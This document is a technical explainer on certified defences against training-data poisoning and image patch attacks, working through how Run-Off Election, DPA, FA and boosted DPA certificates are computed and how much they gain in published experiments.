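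Metzen and Yatsura's defence, BagCert, trains a network directly for certification. Its loss function rewards a larger average margin between the true class and its strongest rival, up to a chosen limit that corresponds to twice the size of the largest patch the defence should withstand. Each region scores every class 0 or 1, so it can approve several classes or none. These scores carry more information than a single vote and still limit each region's influence.

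They also measured how much using the actual margins improves the certificate. A cruder test assumes that every corrupted region had fully supported the winner, so it requires the total margin to exceed twice the number of corrupted regions. With the same trained networks, counting only the margins outside the patch raised certified accuracy by about three points on CIFAR-10, and from 18.9% to 22.9% on ImageNet. For poisoning, in the ensemble of 250 models with equal margins of 0.5, the cruder test would certify only 62 changes instead of 83.

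In a smaller experiment, Metzen and Yatsura replaced the 0-or-1 scores with continuous ones and trained the model five times with each type of score. The 0-or-1 scores reliably reached high accuracy. Softmax scores also trained reliably but reached lower accuracy, which the researchers attribute to forcing the scores of an ambiguous region to add up to 1. With independent scores between 0 and 1 for each class, one run nearly matched the accuracy of the 0-or-1 scores, and the other four did no better than chance. More tuning might have fixed this, but continuous scores gave no advantage in this experiment.

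The defences had the following results on CIFAR-10 against patches covering 2.4% of the image:

| Defence | What it combines | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | Logits after tanh | 84.2% | 9.3% |
| Derandomized smoothing | Hard votes | 83.9% | 56.2% |
| PatchGuard with BagNet | Logits after masking | 83.9% | 47.3% |
| PatchGuard with DS-ResNet | Softmax scores after masking | 84.6% | 57.7% |
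| BagCert | 0-or-1 scores trained for a margin | 86% | 60% |

The low figure for Clipped BagNet shows that a bounded average can have a valid certificate and still certify very little. The networks and training methods also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using scores instead of votes. The gap was smaller on ImageNette with 1% patches, where Clipped BagNet certified 74.6% and derandomized smoothing certified 82.3%.

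These methods have since been superseded as patch defences. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, 2022) replaced the convolutional networks with vision transformers, which process an image as a set of separate pieces, because certified defences had been slow and inaccurate. One of the best had cut ordinary accuracy on ImageNet by 30% and made prediction about a hundred times slower, while certifying 13.9% of images against patches covering 2% of the image.

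Two of the techniques also don't transfer directly to poisoning. PatchGuard's mask works because a patch corrupts neighbouring regions, whereas poisoned samples can affect any r base models. BagCert trains all its regional scores together, but training DPA's base models together would let one poisoned sample affect all of them, so a margin loss would have to work within each part of the data.

### Tests on separately trained models

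A non-exhaustive literature search found no experiment that computes certified radii for averaged softmax scores in a DPA ensemble. In the closest work, Dhasade and colleagues trained 17 models on separate shares of the data and let four of them return arbitrary softmax scores. They ran six attacks and reported the accuracy under the most damaging one. The CIFAR-10 models were small networks trained from scratch, as in DPA, while the CIFAR-100 models started from a pretrained vision transformer.

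| Rule | CIFAR-10, worst attack | CIFAR-100, worst attack | CIFAR-100, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 24.6% | 39.3% | 80.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.2% | 44.9% | 77.8% |
| Median | 27.8% | 41.7% | 73.6% |

Trimming helped by only a few points under the strongest attacks. With no attack, the median lost more than six points on CIFAR-100, and about 13 when the researchers divided the data less evenly, which made the models disagree more.

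These are accuracies under particular attacks, so a certificate for the plain mean could cover at most 24.6% of the CIFAR-10 images if four models can return any scores. The figure might well be higher for a DPA ensemble, because hashing gives each model a similar mix of classes, whereas this experiment deliberately used uneven shares.

Dhasade and colleagues got much better results by training a neural network to combine the scores, using simulated attacks and a trimmed mean inside the network. Under the worst attack, this network kept 48.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 49.6% on CIFAR-100. They trained it on a set-aside 10% of the training data. In a poisoning defence, that data would have to be known to be clean, because a poisoned combining network could change any prediction, however many base models were intact. The experiments did not include a plain majority vote, so they can't show whether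 averaging the scores withstands the attacks better than counting votes.

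## How does Run-Off Election use logits, and how is it certified?

Run-Off Election (ROE) compares the logits of two classes within each base model and records only which is larger, rather than adding logits across models. Each model has one vote per round, however extreme its scores are, so a defender can certify the result by counting votes, as in DPA. The counting takes more work because there are two rounds and an attacker can interfere with both.

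### The two rounds

For each input, the k base models vote twice:

1. Each model votes for its top class. The two classes with the most votes become the finalists.
2. Each model votes for the finalist to which it gives the higher logit. The finalist with more votes is the prediction.

Ties in either round go to the class with the smaller index. Rezaei and colleagues also assume that no model gives two classes the same logit, so every model has a definite vote in the second round. That round reuses the logits from the first, so the models don't have to run again.

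A model whose top class is a finalist votes for that class again, and every other model votes for the finalist with the higher logit. The model from the earlier example, which put deer first, votes for cat in a final against dog. It would still vote for cat if cat's logit were −1.9, only slightly above dog's −2.0.

A model's confidence therefore has no effect on the result, so the defender does not need to choose a temperature, and overconfident models do no extra harm. The drawback is that a weak preference counts as much as a strong one.

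The run-off also does not change how the models are trained, so a defender can add it to an existing DPA or FA ensemble. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, note that it changes only the rule for combining the models, and apply it to ensembles that divide up the input features instead of the training samples. With only two classes, both are always finalists, so the result is the same as a majority vote.

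Voting theorists have studied the same rule for elections. Hillebrand, Manurangsi and colleagues (2026), in *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting*, call it plurality with runoff. Each voter ranks all the candidates once, and both rounds use that ranking. In ROE, a base model's logits provide its ranking of the classes.

### How an attacker can change the result

In an example with nine base models and three classes, A, B and C, ties go to the earlier letter. Four models vote for A, three for B and two for C. Both models that vote for C score A above B.

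Under majority voting, A wins by four votes to three. One poisoned sample can move a vote from A to B and reverse the result, so the certified radius is 0. In a run-off between A and B, the two models that voted for C now vote for A, which wins by six votes to three. If poisoning changes one model's vote, A still leads B by five to four.

That calculation assumes that A and B remain the finalists, but the attacker has three ways to defeat A:

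- **Win the final for B.** This takes two changed models, which turn six to three into four to five.
- **Eliminate A in the first round.** If one of A's voters switches to B and another to C, the count becomes two for A, four for B and three for C.
- **Replace B with C in the final.** If one of B's voters switches to C, the count becomes four for A, two for B and three for C. A then faces C.

Replacing B with C in the final takes only one change, but A loses only if C can then win the final. This depends on how B's voters rank A and C, which had no influence on the original prediction. If all three score A above C, the two that still vote for B in the first round vote for A in the final, and A wins six to three. If all three score C above A, those two vote for C, and C wins five to four.

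In the second case, the run-off has a radius of 0, just like majority voting, even though A won the original final comfortably. One poisoned sample can make a single model rank C above B, which puts C in the final instead of B. C then beats A because enough models already ranked C above A.

### 1v1 and 2v1 certificates

Rezaei and colleagues build their certificate from two simpler guarantees about pairs and triples of classes. Both use a slightly different vote gap from the one in the DPA formula:

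gap(c, c′) = N(c) − N(c′) + 1[c′ > c]

Here N(c) is the number of votes for c, and the last term adds 1 if c has the smaller index and so would win a tie. The DPA formula instead subtracts 1 when c would lose a tie, so the gap here is always one larger than DPA's. This gap is positive exactly when c is ahead of c′, so an attacker who wants c′ ahead has to reduce it to 0 or less.

A *1v1 certificate* for c against c′, written Certv1(c, c′), is a proven lower bound on the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs to put c′ ahead of c. If c′ is already ahead, the certificate is 0.

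A *2v1 certificate* for c against two rivals c₁ and c₂, written Certv2(c, c₁, c₂), is a lower bound on the number of training-set changes an attacker needs to put both rivals ahead of c. With fewer changes, c stays ahead of at least one rival, which is enough to reach the final. The definition printed in the paper requires c to stay ahead of both, but Hammoudeh and Lowd require only one.

These certificates give the number of changes an attacker needs, so the certified radius, which is the number of changes a prediction can withstand, is the certificate minus one. For example, with a certificate of 2, one poisoned sample can't change the result but two might, so the radius is 1.

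### Combining them into one guarantee

Let W be the predicted class and R the losing finalist. R may have had more votes than W in the first round. For W to miss the final, two other classes must both overtake it, and the attacker can choose the easiest pair:

Cert^R1 = min over c₁, c₂ ≠ W of Certv2(W, c₁, c₂)

For W to reach the final and lose to some class c, two conditions must hold. First-round votes must put c ahead of R, and more models must score c above W than the reverse. Each condition has its own 1v1 certificate. The attacker again chooses the easiest class:

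Cert^R2 = min over c ≠ W of max { Certv1(R, c) in the first-round votes, Certv1(W, c) in the two-way vote }

In the two-way vote, each of the k models votes for whichever of W and c it gives the higher logit. If c is R, it is already in the final, so the first certificate is 0 and only the two-way vote matters. The same formula therefore covers both the original final and a final against a new opponent.

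The theorem of Rezaei and colleagues says that the prediction stays the same if the number of insertions and deletions is below the smaller of Cert^R1 and Cert^R2. The certified radius is therefore

r = min { Cert^R1, Cert^R2 } − 1

This holds because an attacker who makes fewer changes than either number cannot put two classes ahead of W, so W reaches the final. To beat W there, a class c would have to be R or have overtaken R, and it would also have to win the two-way vote against W. Meeting both conditions takes at least as many changes as meeting the harder one, and therefore at least Cert^R2. The attacker makes fewer, so no class can beat W.

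The formula takes the maximum of the two certificates instead of adding them because one poisoned sample can help with both conditions. In the nine-model ensemble, suppose two of B's three voters score C above A and the third scores A above C. A then wins the two-way vote against C by five to four. Moving C past B takes one change, and so does making C beat A. The attacker can do both by poisoning the third B voter so that it puts C first. C then has three first-round votes to B's two, and wins the final by five to four. Adding the certificates would give two and wrongly certify a radius of 1.

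The certificate uses more of the logits than the prediction does, though both use only their order. The prediction needs only each model's top class and its choice between the two finalists. The certificate compares the winning class W with every other class in every model, because any of those classes might reach the final after an attack.

### Calculating the certificate for DPA

In DPA, one poisoned sample can narrow the gap between c and c′ by at most two, so

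Certv1(c, c′) = ⌈ max(0, gap(c, c′)) / 2 ⌉

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. For two classes this gives the usual DPA radius plus one.

For a 2v1 certificate, the attacker has to divide votes between two rivals. Moving a vote from c to c₁ narrows c's gap with c₁ by two, and its gap with c₂ by one because c has lost a vote. The best choice at each step depends on both gaps. Rezaei and colleagues solve this with dynamic programming, which builds the answer for large gaps from the answers for smaller ones.

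Let i and j be the two gaps, with any negative gap replaced by 0, and let dp[i, j] be the number of changes required. If both gaps are at least 2,

dp[i, j] = 1 + min { dp[i − 1, j − 2], dp[i − 2, j − 1] }

The 1 counts the current change, and the two options correspond to giving the vote to c₂ or to c₁. If either gap is 0 or 1, then

dp[i, j] = ⌈ max(i, j) / 2 ⌉

In this case the attacker can give every vote to the rival with the larger gap. A remaining gap of 1 closes by itself as soon as c loses a vote. The first few values are:

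| Gap with c₁ (i) | j = 0 | j = 1 | j = 2 | j = 3 | j = 4 | j = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The recursion has a simple closed form:

dp[i, j] = max { ⌈ max(i, j) / 2 ⌉, ⌈ (i + j) / 3 ⌉ }

The first term holds because one change narrows a single gap by at most two, and the second because one change narrows the two gaps by at most three in total. When the gaps are equal and large, eliminating a class takes about a third more changes than letting one rival overtake it.

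Hammoudeh and Lowd write the certificate directly as a radius, rounding down instead of up, which gives the same result. They also note that the defender can fill in the table once and reuse it for every input. Because the table's values never decrease as either gap grows, the two rivals with the smallest gaps determine Cert^R1 for DPA.

In the nine-model example, A's gap is 4 − 3 + 1 = 2 with B and 4 − 2 + 1 = 3 with C. The table gives dp[2, 3] = 2, so eliminating A takes two changes. Winning the final for B also takes two, because the gap there is 6 − 3 + 1 = 4. For C to overtake B takes one change. The rest depends on B's three voters:

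| B's voters that score C above A | Two-way vote, A to C | Certv1(A, C) | Changes needed for C to win | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 to 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 to 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 to 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 to 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, C already wins the two-way vote, so its only obstacle is reaching the final.

The calculation changes if the run-off reverses the first-round result. Suppose C's two voters score B above A, so that B wins the final by five to four. A is already ahead of B in the first round, so B misses the final as soon as C also overtakes it. B's gap with C is 2 and dp[0, 2] = 1, so changing one vote from B to C is enough to keep B out of the final, and the radius is 0.

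When a class wins both rounds, eliminating it in the first round takes at least as many changes as overturning a majority vote, because two classes have to overtake it instead of one. If the run-off then has a smaller certified radius than majority voting, it is because fewer changes could make the class lose the second round, either to R or to a new opponent.

### When a third class is close behind

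In the earlier ensemble of 250 models, the winner got 100 votes, the runner-up 70 and the other classes 80 combined. A run-off result of 148 to 102 between the top two gives a certified radius of 23, provided that the attacker can't do better by changing which classes reach the run-off.

Whether the attacker can do better depends on how the other 80 votes are distributed. Suppose there are ten classes, and ties go to the winner first and the runner-up second. If the 80 votes are spread evenly, each of the other eight classes has 10. The attacker then needs 31 changes to lift one of them past the runner-up, and 46 to eliminate the winner. Overturning the original final takes fewer changes than either, so the radius is 23.

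Now suppose that one class has 60 of those votes and the remaining 20 are spread among the other classes. Eliminating the winner takes 24 changes, which still allows a radius of 23. But the class with 60 votes can overtake the runner-up after only six changes, so its two-way vote against the winner becomes important:

| Two-way vote, winner to third class | Changes to win that vote | Changes needed for third class to win | Certified radius |
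|---|---|---|---|
| 148 to 102 | 24 | 24 | 23 |
| 140 to 110 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| 128 to 122 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

All three rows have the same votes in the first round and in the original final, and majority voting would certify a radius of 15 in each. The run-off's certified radius ranges from 23 down to 5. The run-off does badly when a class narrowly misses the final but is many models' second choice, because a small attack can then put that class in the final, where the vote is much closer.

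### How tight is the certificate?

Taking the maximum of two certificates is safe, but it can underestimate the number of changes required. Although one poisoned sample can help with both conditions, the samples that help most with one may do little for the other.

For example, suppose thirteen models give A eight votes, B four and C one. The model that votes for C scores A above B, and the four that vote for B score C above A. C needs two changes to overtake B, since their gap is 4 − 1 + 1 = 4. It also needs two changes to beat A, because A leads their two-way vote eight to five. Every other way of defeating A takes at least three changes. The theorem therefore gives a certificate of 2 and a radius of 1.

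In fact, two changes can't defeat A. To win the two-way vote, C has to gain two of A's voters, because B's voters already score C above A. Moving those two votes to C narrows its first-round gap with B from four to two, so C still doesn't reach the run-off. C also has to take a vote from B, so the attacker needs three changes and the true radius is 2. Majority voting would have certified this radius, since A leads B by eight to four, so in this case the run-off is as robust as the majority vote but certifies a smaller radius.

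A defender could close this gap by replacing the lower bound with an exact calculation from election research. The *margin of victory* is the smallest number of voters who would have to change their rankings to alter the result. If an attacker can make a poisoned DPA model output any logits, the true radius is the margin of victory minus one, and no certificate based only on the models' outputs can exceed it. Hillebrand and colleagues report that Xia showed in 2012 how to compute this margin for plurality with runoff in polynomial time.

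Hillebrand and colleagues study how much random noise an election can tolerate when officials publish the winner without revealing individual votes. One of their proofs also gives an upper limit on the number of changes an attacker needs. The attack in the proof moves enough votes from the losing finalist to a new class, then raises that class above the winner in enough additional rankings. It makes separate changes for each step, so the true number of changes needed to win with a given new finalist lies between the larger of the two 1v1 certificates and their sum. In the thirteen-model example, these limits are 2 and 4, and the true number is 3.

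More rounds would use more of each model's ranking, but the result could be much harder to certify. The single transferable vote, for example, eliminates one class at a time and transfers its votes. Hillebrand and colleagues prove that even approximating the margin of victory under this rule to within a factor of n^(1−ζ) is NP-hard, where n is the number of voters and ζ is any positive constant. NP-hard problems have no known efficient algorithm that works in every case. A defender could still certify some predictions with a lower bound on the margin, but with two rounds it is feasible to compute the margin exactly.

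### Calculating the certificate for FA

In FA, the damage depends on which bucket of data the attacker poisons. Rezaei and colleagues define a bucket's *poisoning power* as the most by which poisoning it can narrow the gap between c and c′. Each of the d models trained on the bucket adds 2 to this power if it votes for c, 1 if it votes for a third class and 0 if it already votes for c′.

To find the 1v1 certificate, the defender adds up the buckets' poisoning powers from the largest down and counts how many buckets it takes for the total to reach the gap. This carries over the bound that Wang and colleagues proved for majority voting in FA.

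The bound may overestimate the attack's effect. If two poisoned buckets feed the same model, the sum counts that model twice, although the attacker can switch its vote only once. This can make the certificate smaller than necessary but never too large.

The same calculation works for the final round, where every model votes for one of two classes. A model then contributes 2 if it scores W above the rival and 0 otherwise.

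The dynamic programme for DPA doesn't carry over, because one bucket can change d votes in many combinations. For the 2v1 certificate, Rezaei and colleagues add c's gaps over c₁ and c₂. If c₁ and c₂ are both ahead of c, neither gap is positive, so their sum isn't either. Poisoning a model can narrow the summed gap by 3 if it votes for c, by 1 if it votes for a class outside the three, and by 0 if it votes for c₁ or c₂. The defender again adds up the most powerful buckets until the total reaches the summed gap.

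The summed gap is a poor estimate of the changes needed if one rival is already far ahead, because that rival's negative gap can cancel the other's deficit. Putting both rivals ahead requires at least as many changes as either 1v1 certificate, so the defender can safely use the largest of the three bounds. With d = 1, this gives the closed form for DPA.

The earlier FA example had twelve models, with six votes for cat and two each for dog, deer and bird. Each of the twelve buckets feeds one cat voter and one other model. Suppose cat wins all ties, dog wins ties with deer and bird, and every model whose top class is neither cat nor a given rival scores cat above that rival. Under majority voting, the gap for dog is 6 − 2 + 1 = 5. The most powerful buckets each feed one cat voter and one deer or bird voter, giving them a power of 3. Two of these buckets are enough to close the gap, so the certificate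 is 2 and the radius is 1.

In the run-off, cat leads dog by ten votes to two, a gap of 9. A bucket that feeds a cat voter and a deer or bird voter now has a power of 4, because both models score cat above dog. Two such buckets have a combined power of only 8, so the attacker needs three.

To eliminate cat in favour of dog and deer, the attacker must close a total gap of 5 + 5 = 10. The most powerful buckets each feed a cat voter and a bird voter, with a power of 3 + 1 = 4, so this also takes at least three buckets. Deer can overtake dog with one poisoned bucket, but winning the final against cat still takes three. The same holds for bird and for every other pair of rivals. The certificate is therefore 3, and the run-off raises the radius from 1 to 2.

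Certification takes more computation for FA than for DPA. A bucket's power depends on which classes the defender is comparing, so the two rivals with the smallest gaps aren't necessarily the easiest pair for the attacker. The defender therefore has to check every pair of rivals, which means 861 pairs per prediction for a traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes. These checks don't require training another model or knowing how strongly any model favours a class.

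## How much does Run-Off Election gain, and when does it lose?

Adding a run-off to a DPA ensemble usually raises the certified fraction by a few percentage points at large budgets and changes it very little at small ones. Rezaei and colleagues report a gain of 27.68 points over FA, but nearly all of that gain comes from training extra models on each part of the data, and much of the gain has no published explanation.

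Their experiments follow the setup that Wang and colleagues used to test FA, and their DPA and FA baselines come from the same work. Every base model is a Network-in-Network, a fairly small convolutional network for images. The tests cover three datasets, and all the results are certified fractions:

| Dataset | Classes | Parts | Images per part | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 1,200 | 50 | 600 |
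| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 10 | 50 | 1,000 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 10 | 250 | 200 | 125 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 50 | 784 | 25 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 100 | 392 | 50 |

### The run-off on its own

The first comparison leaves the DPA ensemble as it is and changes only the voting rule. These two results show a large gain and a small loss, with FA for comparison:

| Setting | DPA | DPA with run-off | FA, d = 16 |
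|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 250 parts, 40 changes | 18.99% | 23.16% | 22.00% |
| GTSRB, 100 parts, 5 changes | 46.16% | 46.09% | 48.19% |

On CIFAR-10, at 40 changes to the training data, the run-off certifies 23.16% of the 10,000 test images and plain DPA certifies 18.99%, a difference of 417 images. Plain DPA certifies 25.81% at 30 changes, so by interpolation it would certify 23.16% at about 34. The run-off therefore certifies the same number of images against about six more changes, or 18% more.

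Run-Off Election also beats FA in this setting, with 250 models instead of 4,000. Rezaei and colleagues report about 3 hours of training, compared with 47.3 hours for FA with d = 16. This difference is expected because FA trains sixteen times as many models, each on the same amount of data. The extra models are more useful on GTSRB, where FA is about two points ahead of both DPA and Run-Off Election.

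The loss of 0.07 points on GTSRB is about nine of the 12,630 test images, which is probably too few to mean anything. Wang and colleagues' results suggest how much certified fractions vary when the base models change. FA's certificate is never weaker than DPA's for the same set of votes, but FA with d = 3 certified 0.30 points less than DPA on CIFAR-10 with 250 parts and 30 changes, and FA with d = 8 certified 0.81 points less on GTSRB with 50 parts and 15 changes. Wang and colleagues point out that the two methods use different base models. Changing the models can evidently move the result by several tenths of a point, which is far more than the loss of 0.07 and far less than the gain of 4.17. Rezaei and colleagues also ran repeated trials, which check this variation more directly.

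### How large a majority the final needs

The budget determines how many dissenting models the run-off has to win over. To certify r changes among k models, the winner needs at least k/2 + r votes in the final, assuming that it wins ties. As a share of the models, that is 1/2 + r/k:

| Parts | Budget | Votes needed in the final | Share of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 55 | 55% |
| 250 | 40 | 165 | 66% |
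| 250 | 50 | 175 | 70% |
| 50 | 20 | 45 | 90% |

Majority voting has no such threshold, but the winner must lead every rival by 2r votes. Suppose 110 of 250 models vote for the correct class, 40 for the runner-up and 100 for eight other classes in roughly equal numbers. The lead of 70 gives a majority-vote radius of 35, short of a budget of 40. If 60 of the other 100 models score the correct class above the runner-up, it wins the final by 170 to 80, and the radius rises to 45 provided that no other class would do better against it. The image then counts towards the certified fraction at 40 changes, which it does not under majority voting.

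The run-off can improve on majority voting much less with 50 models and a budget of 20. With ten classes, majority voting certifies 20 changes only if at least 41 models vote for the winner. The run-off can certify the same number with 32 votes, but only if, for each other class, at least 45 of the 50 models score the winner higher. Few images are likely to have so many models that choose the wrong class but still score the correct one above almost every other class.

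### Boosted DPA

Rezaei and colleagues also propose a stronger form of DPA, called boosted DPA or DPA\*. It trains d models on each part of the data with different random seeds, then averages their logits. The ensemble treats each part's averaged logits as the scores of a single base model.

Suppose d = 2 and one part's two models score an image as follows:

| Model | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 2.5 |
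| Second | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 3.0 | 1.75 |

The first model alone would vote for dog, but the part votes for cat. DPA\* therefore uses score-based aggregation even without a run-off.

Averaging raw logits is safe within a part, although averaging them over the whole ensemble would leave nothing certified. A poisoned sample reaches all d models trained on its part, so the proof already assumes that the attacker controls that part's vote. The part still has only one vote in each round, however extreme the poisoned logits are. The DPA and run-off certificates therefore both apply unchanged. For DPA\*, there are k voters and the largest possible radius is k/2.

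DPA\* can improve the quality of each vote. Two networks trained on the same 200 images from different random starting points may disagree about a difficult test image, and averaging removes some of this random variation. However, DPA\* requires d times as many models, both in training and in prediction. With 50 parts and d = 32, every prediction needs 1,600 models.

FA and DPA\* have the same number of models for the same k and d, so Rezaei and colleagues compare them using about the same amount of compute. FA trains its extra models on different combinations of data and uses the overlaps to tighten the certificate, while DPA\* trains them on identical data to make the votes more accurate.

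### Where the 27.68 points come from

The largest gain over FA is on CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, d = 32 and a budget of 20. Comparing DPA\* with and without the run-off shows how little of that gain the run-off supplies. With 250 parts, d = 16 and a budget of 50, the result is almost the reverse:

| Setting | DPA | FA | DPA\* | DPA\* with run-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 parts, d = 32, 20 changes | 19.36% | 19.93% | 46.95% | 47.61% |
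| 250 parts, d = 16, 50 changes | 13.55% | 15.79% | 16.55% | 19.83% |

In the 50-part setting, DPA\* alone beats FA by 27.02 points, and the run-off adds 0.66. In the 250-part setting, the total gain over FA is only 4.04 points, but 3.28 of them come from the run-off.

The size of the required majority probably explains much of this contrast. At 50 parts, 45 of the 50 voters (90%) must prefer the winner, which leaves few other votes to redistribute. At 250 parts, the winner needs only 70% of the voters. Each voter is also trained on only 200 images, so more of them will have chosen some other class, and their votes can be redistributed in the final.

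The jump in DPA\* itself is harder to explain. With 50 parts and a budget of 20, the certified fraction grows with d as follows:

| Models per part (d) | Certified fraction | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain DPA) | 19.36% | |
| 16 | 25.97% | 6.61 points |
| 32 | 46.95% | 20.98 points |

Increasing the number of models per part from 1 to 16 adds less than seven points, while increasing it from 16 to 32 adds 21. In the other settings Rezaei and colleagues report, going from 16 to 32 barely changes the result.

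The reported figures imply that about 2,100 more test images crossed the threshold for 20 changes with 32 models than with 16. Crossing it requires at least 41 of the 50 parts to vote for the correct class. This gain is unexpected, because the parts should cast nearly the same votes with 32 models as with 16. If the d training runs differ independently, averaging reduces the variance caused by the random seed to 1/d of its original value, which leaves about 6% at d = 16 and 3% at d = 32.

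If the figures are right, the jump must also appear at a budget of 15. A certified fraction never rises as the budget grows, so DPA\* with d = 32 must also certify at least 46.95% of the images at 15 changes, compared with 36.03% for FA with d = 32.

Better training could produce a gain of this size. In the Lethal Dose experiments of Wang and colleagues, better data augmentation roughly doubled DPA's tolerance, though the augmented models also trained for three times as many epochs as the baseline, with smaller batches and a lower learning rate. The improvement from DPA\* with d = 32 is similar, as it certifies about as many images at 20 changes (46.95%) as plain DPA does at 10 (46.44%). But Rezaei and colleagues say they trained their models in the same way as in the FA experiments. An error in training, certification or reporting could also explain the numbers. A non-exhaustive search found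 no published explanation or independent rerun.

Without a rerun, the 27.68 points are weak evidence for DPA\* and almost none for the run-off. The result at d = 16 is more plausible. With the same number of models, DPA\* certifies 25.97%, compared with 19.90% for FA. The best evidence for the run-off is the two CIFAR-10 results with 250 parts, where it adds 4.17 points to plain DPA and 3.28 to DPA\*.

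### Losses at small budgets

Rezaei and colleagues attribute the losses at small budgets to the models that the run-off brings into the final, which may be inaccurate on the image. This may also explain why the losses disappear at larger budgets. At a budget of 5, the certified fraction depends mostly on images with narrow leads, where many models are uncertain and the votes added in the final may be close to random. At a budget of 40, it depends on images that already have a clear winner. Models that misclassified such an image may still rank the correct class fairly high, so their votes in the final tend to widen its lead.

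Inaccurate votes can lower the certified fraction by reversing a correct prediction, so that the image fails at every budget. They can also leave the prediction correct but reduce the winner's lead in the final, or in a possible final against a third class. Third classes may be a particular problem for traffic signs, because several of the 43 classes are speed limits that differ only in the number. Even if the run-off is as robust as the majority vote, its certificate may be too conservative to prove it.

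The certified fraction combines these effects. A defender could separate them by running both rules on the same base models and counting the images whose prediction changes. For the remaining images, the exact margin of victory would show how much of the loss is real and how much comes from a loose certificate.

### A case where the run-off is less robust

The following ensemble of 19 models shows a real loss of robustness and a loose certificate together. Ties go to the earlier letter, and the models rank three classes as follows:

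| Models | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | B or C | B or C |
| 5 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |

Under majority voting, A leads B by five votes. Two changes can at most narrow the lead to eight votes for A and seven for B. A third change would put B ahead by eight to seven. The certified radius is therefore 2, and it is exact.

With a run-off, A looks safer at first, because the four models that chose C now vote for A. A beats B 14 to 5 in the final, so B would need to take five of A's votes to win.

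But an attacker can help C instead. If two of A's voters switch to C, the first round gives A eight votes, C six and B five. B drops out, and its five voters all score C above A, so C wins the final by 11 to 8. Two changes therefore defeat A in Run-Off Election, while majority voting withstands any two changes.

A single change isn't enough. If one of A's voters switches to C, B and C tie at five votes each, and B reaches the final because ties go to the earlier letter. If one of B's voters switches to C, C reaches the final, but A still wins 10 to 9. The run-off therefore withstands exactly one change.

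The certificate proves even less. C needs one change to overtake B and one to win the two-way vote against A. The certificate takes the larger of these numbers, 1, and subtracts 1 to get a radius of 0. It ignores that the two changes must be to different models. To overtake B with a single change, C must take a vote from B, but B's voters already prefer C to A, so this doesn't help C in the two-way vote. To win that vote, C must take a vote from A.

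An exact calculation would raise the radius from 0 to 1, which is still below the 2 that majority voting certifies. So a better certificate could recover only half of what the run-off loses in this example. The rest of the loss comes from the rule itself, which lets an attacker replace a weak opponent with a stronger one.

As with the temperature of a softmax average, the defender can't safely pick whichever rule certifies more for each image, because poisoned models could change the choice. Choosing one rule for all images in advance, based on the attack size that matters most, avoids this problem.

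### An independent test with real attacks

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, tested an ensemble of 250 models with a run-off against two clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew and Sleeper Agent. The poisoned images in these attacks keep their correct labels and carry changes that people can't easily see. The attacker altered 500 of the 50,000 training images. Witches' Brew tries to make the trained model misclassify a chosen image, and Sleeper Agent plants a backdoor.

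Hong and colleagues' own defence adds noise to the training images and then removes it with a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into pictures. This tends to erase the attacker's changes. They repeated each attack 100 times with different targets:

| Defence | Accuracy under Witches' Brew | Attack success | Accuracy under Sleeper Agent | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 65% | 92.4% | 35% |
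| Run-off ensemble | 70.2% | 10% | 68.6% | 12% |
| Denoising | 86.5% | 9% | 86.0% | 17% |
| FrieNDs (trains with added noise) | 87.6% | 8% | 87.4% | 14% |
| DP-SGD (adds noise to training updates) | 76.0% | 4% | 74.8% | 5% |

The run-off ensemble stops most of the attacks, although 500 altered images are far more than its certificate could cover. Poisoning may not explain all of the 10% that still succeed. The ensemble misclassifies 30% of images, and if these errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 3% of all images would land in the attacker's chosen class by chance.

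With 100 runs per attack, the differences in attack success between the run-off and denoising are too small to show which defends better. The accuracy difference of 16 to 17 points is clear, and it is the main drawback of splitting the data. The run-off can't be responsible for much of it, because each model is trained on only a small part of the training set whichever rule combines the votes.

The reported accuracy is surprisingly high for 250 separate parts of the training data, since Levine and Feizi's DPA ensemble reached 55.65% with 250 parts and 70.16% with 50. There may have been fewer parts, with several of the 250 models trained on each, or the training may have been better.

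The certificates cover different attacks, so the table doesn't show which defence has the stronger guarantee. The denoising certificate limits how much the attacker alters the pixels of existing images, and doesn't cover arbitrary insertions. It is also probabilistic and requires training many models, 10,000 in Hong and colleagues' certification experiment. Using the defence without a certificate requires only one. The denoiser comes from outside the training set, so the defender has to trust it.

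The run-off ensemble also requires training all its models from scratch, so Hong and colleagues could not test it against Bullseye Polytope, an attack on models that start from a pretrained network.

### Is it still the strongest method of its kind?

Run-Off Election is probably still the strongest published way to combine a DPA or FA ensemble using only the models' outputs, at least for large budgets and attackers who can insert and delete samples. A non-exhaustive search found no later rule with better results on the same benchmarks, but also no independent replication of the certified fractions. Most later work compares against plain DPA, so the method's lead has had little testing.

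In 2026, Mohgaonkar and colleagues still described partition-based ensembles as the state of the art against general poisoning, and cited Run-Off Election as one of them. Their own white-box certificate covers only label flips, and they compared it with the majority-vote certificate.

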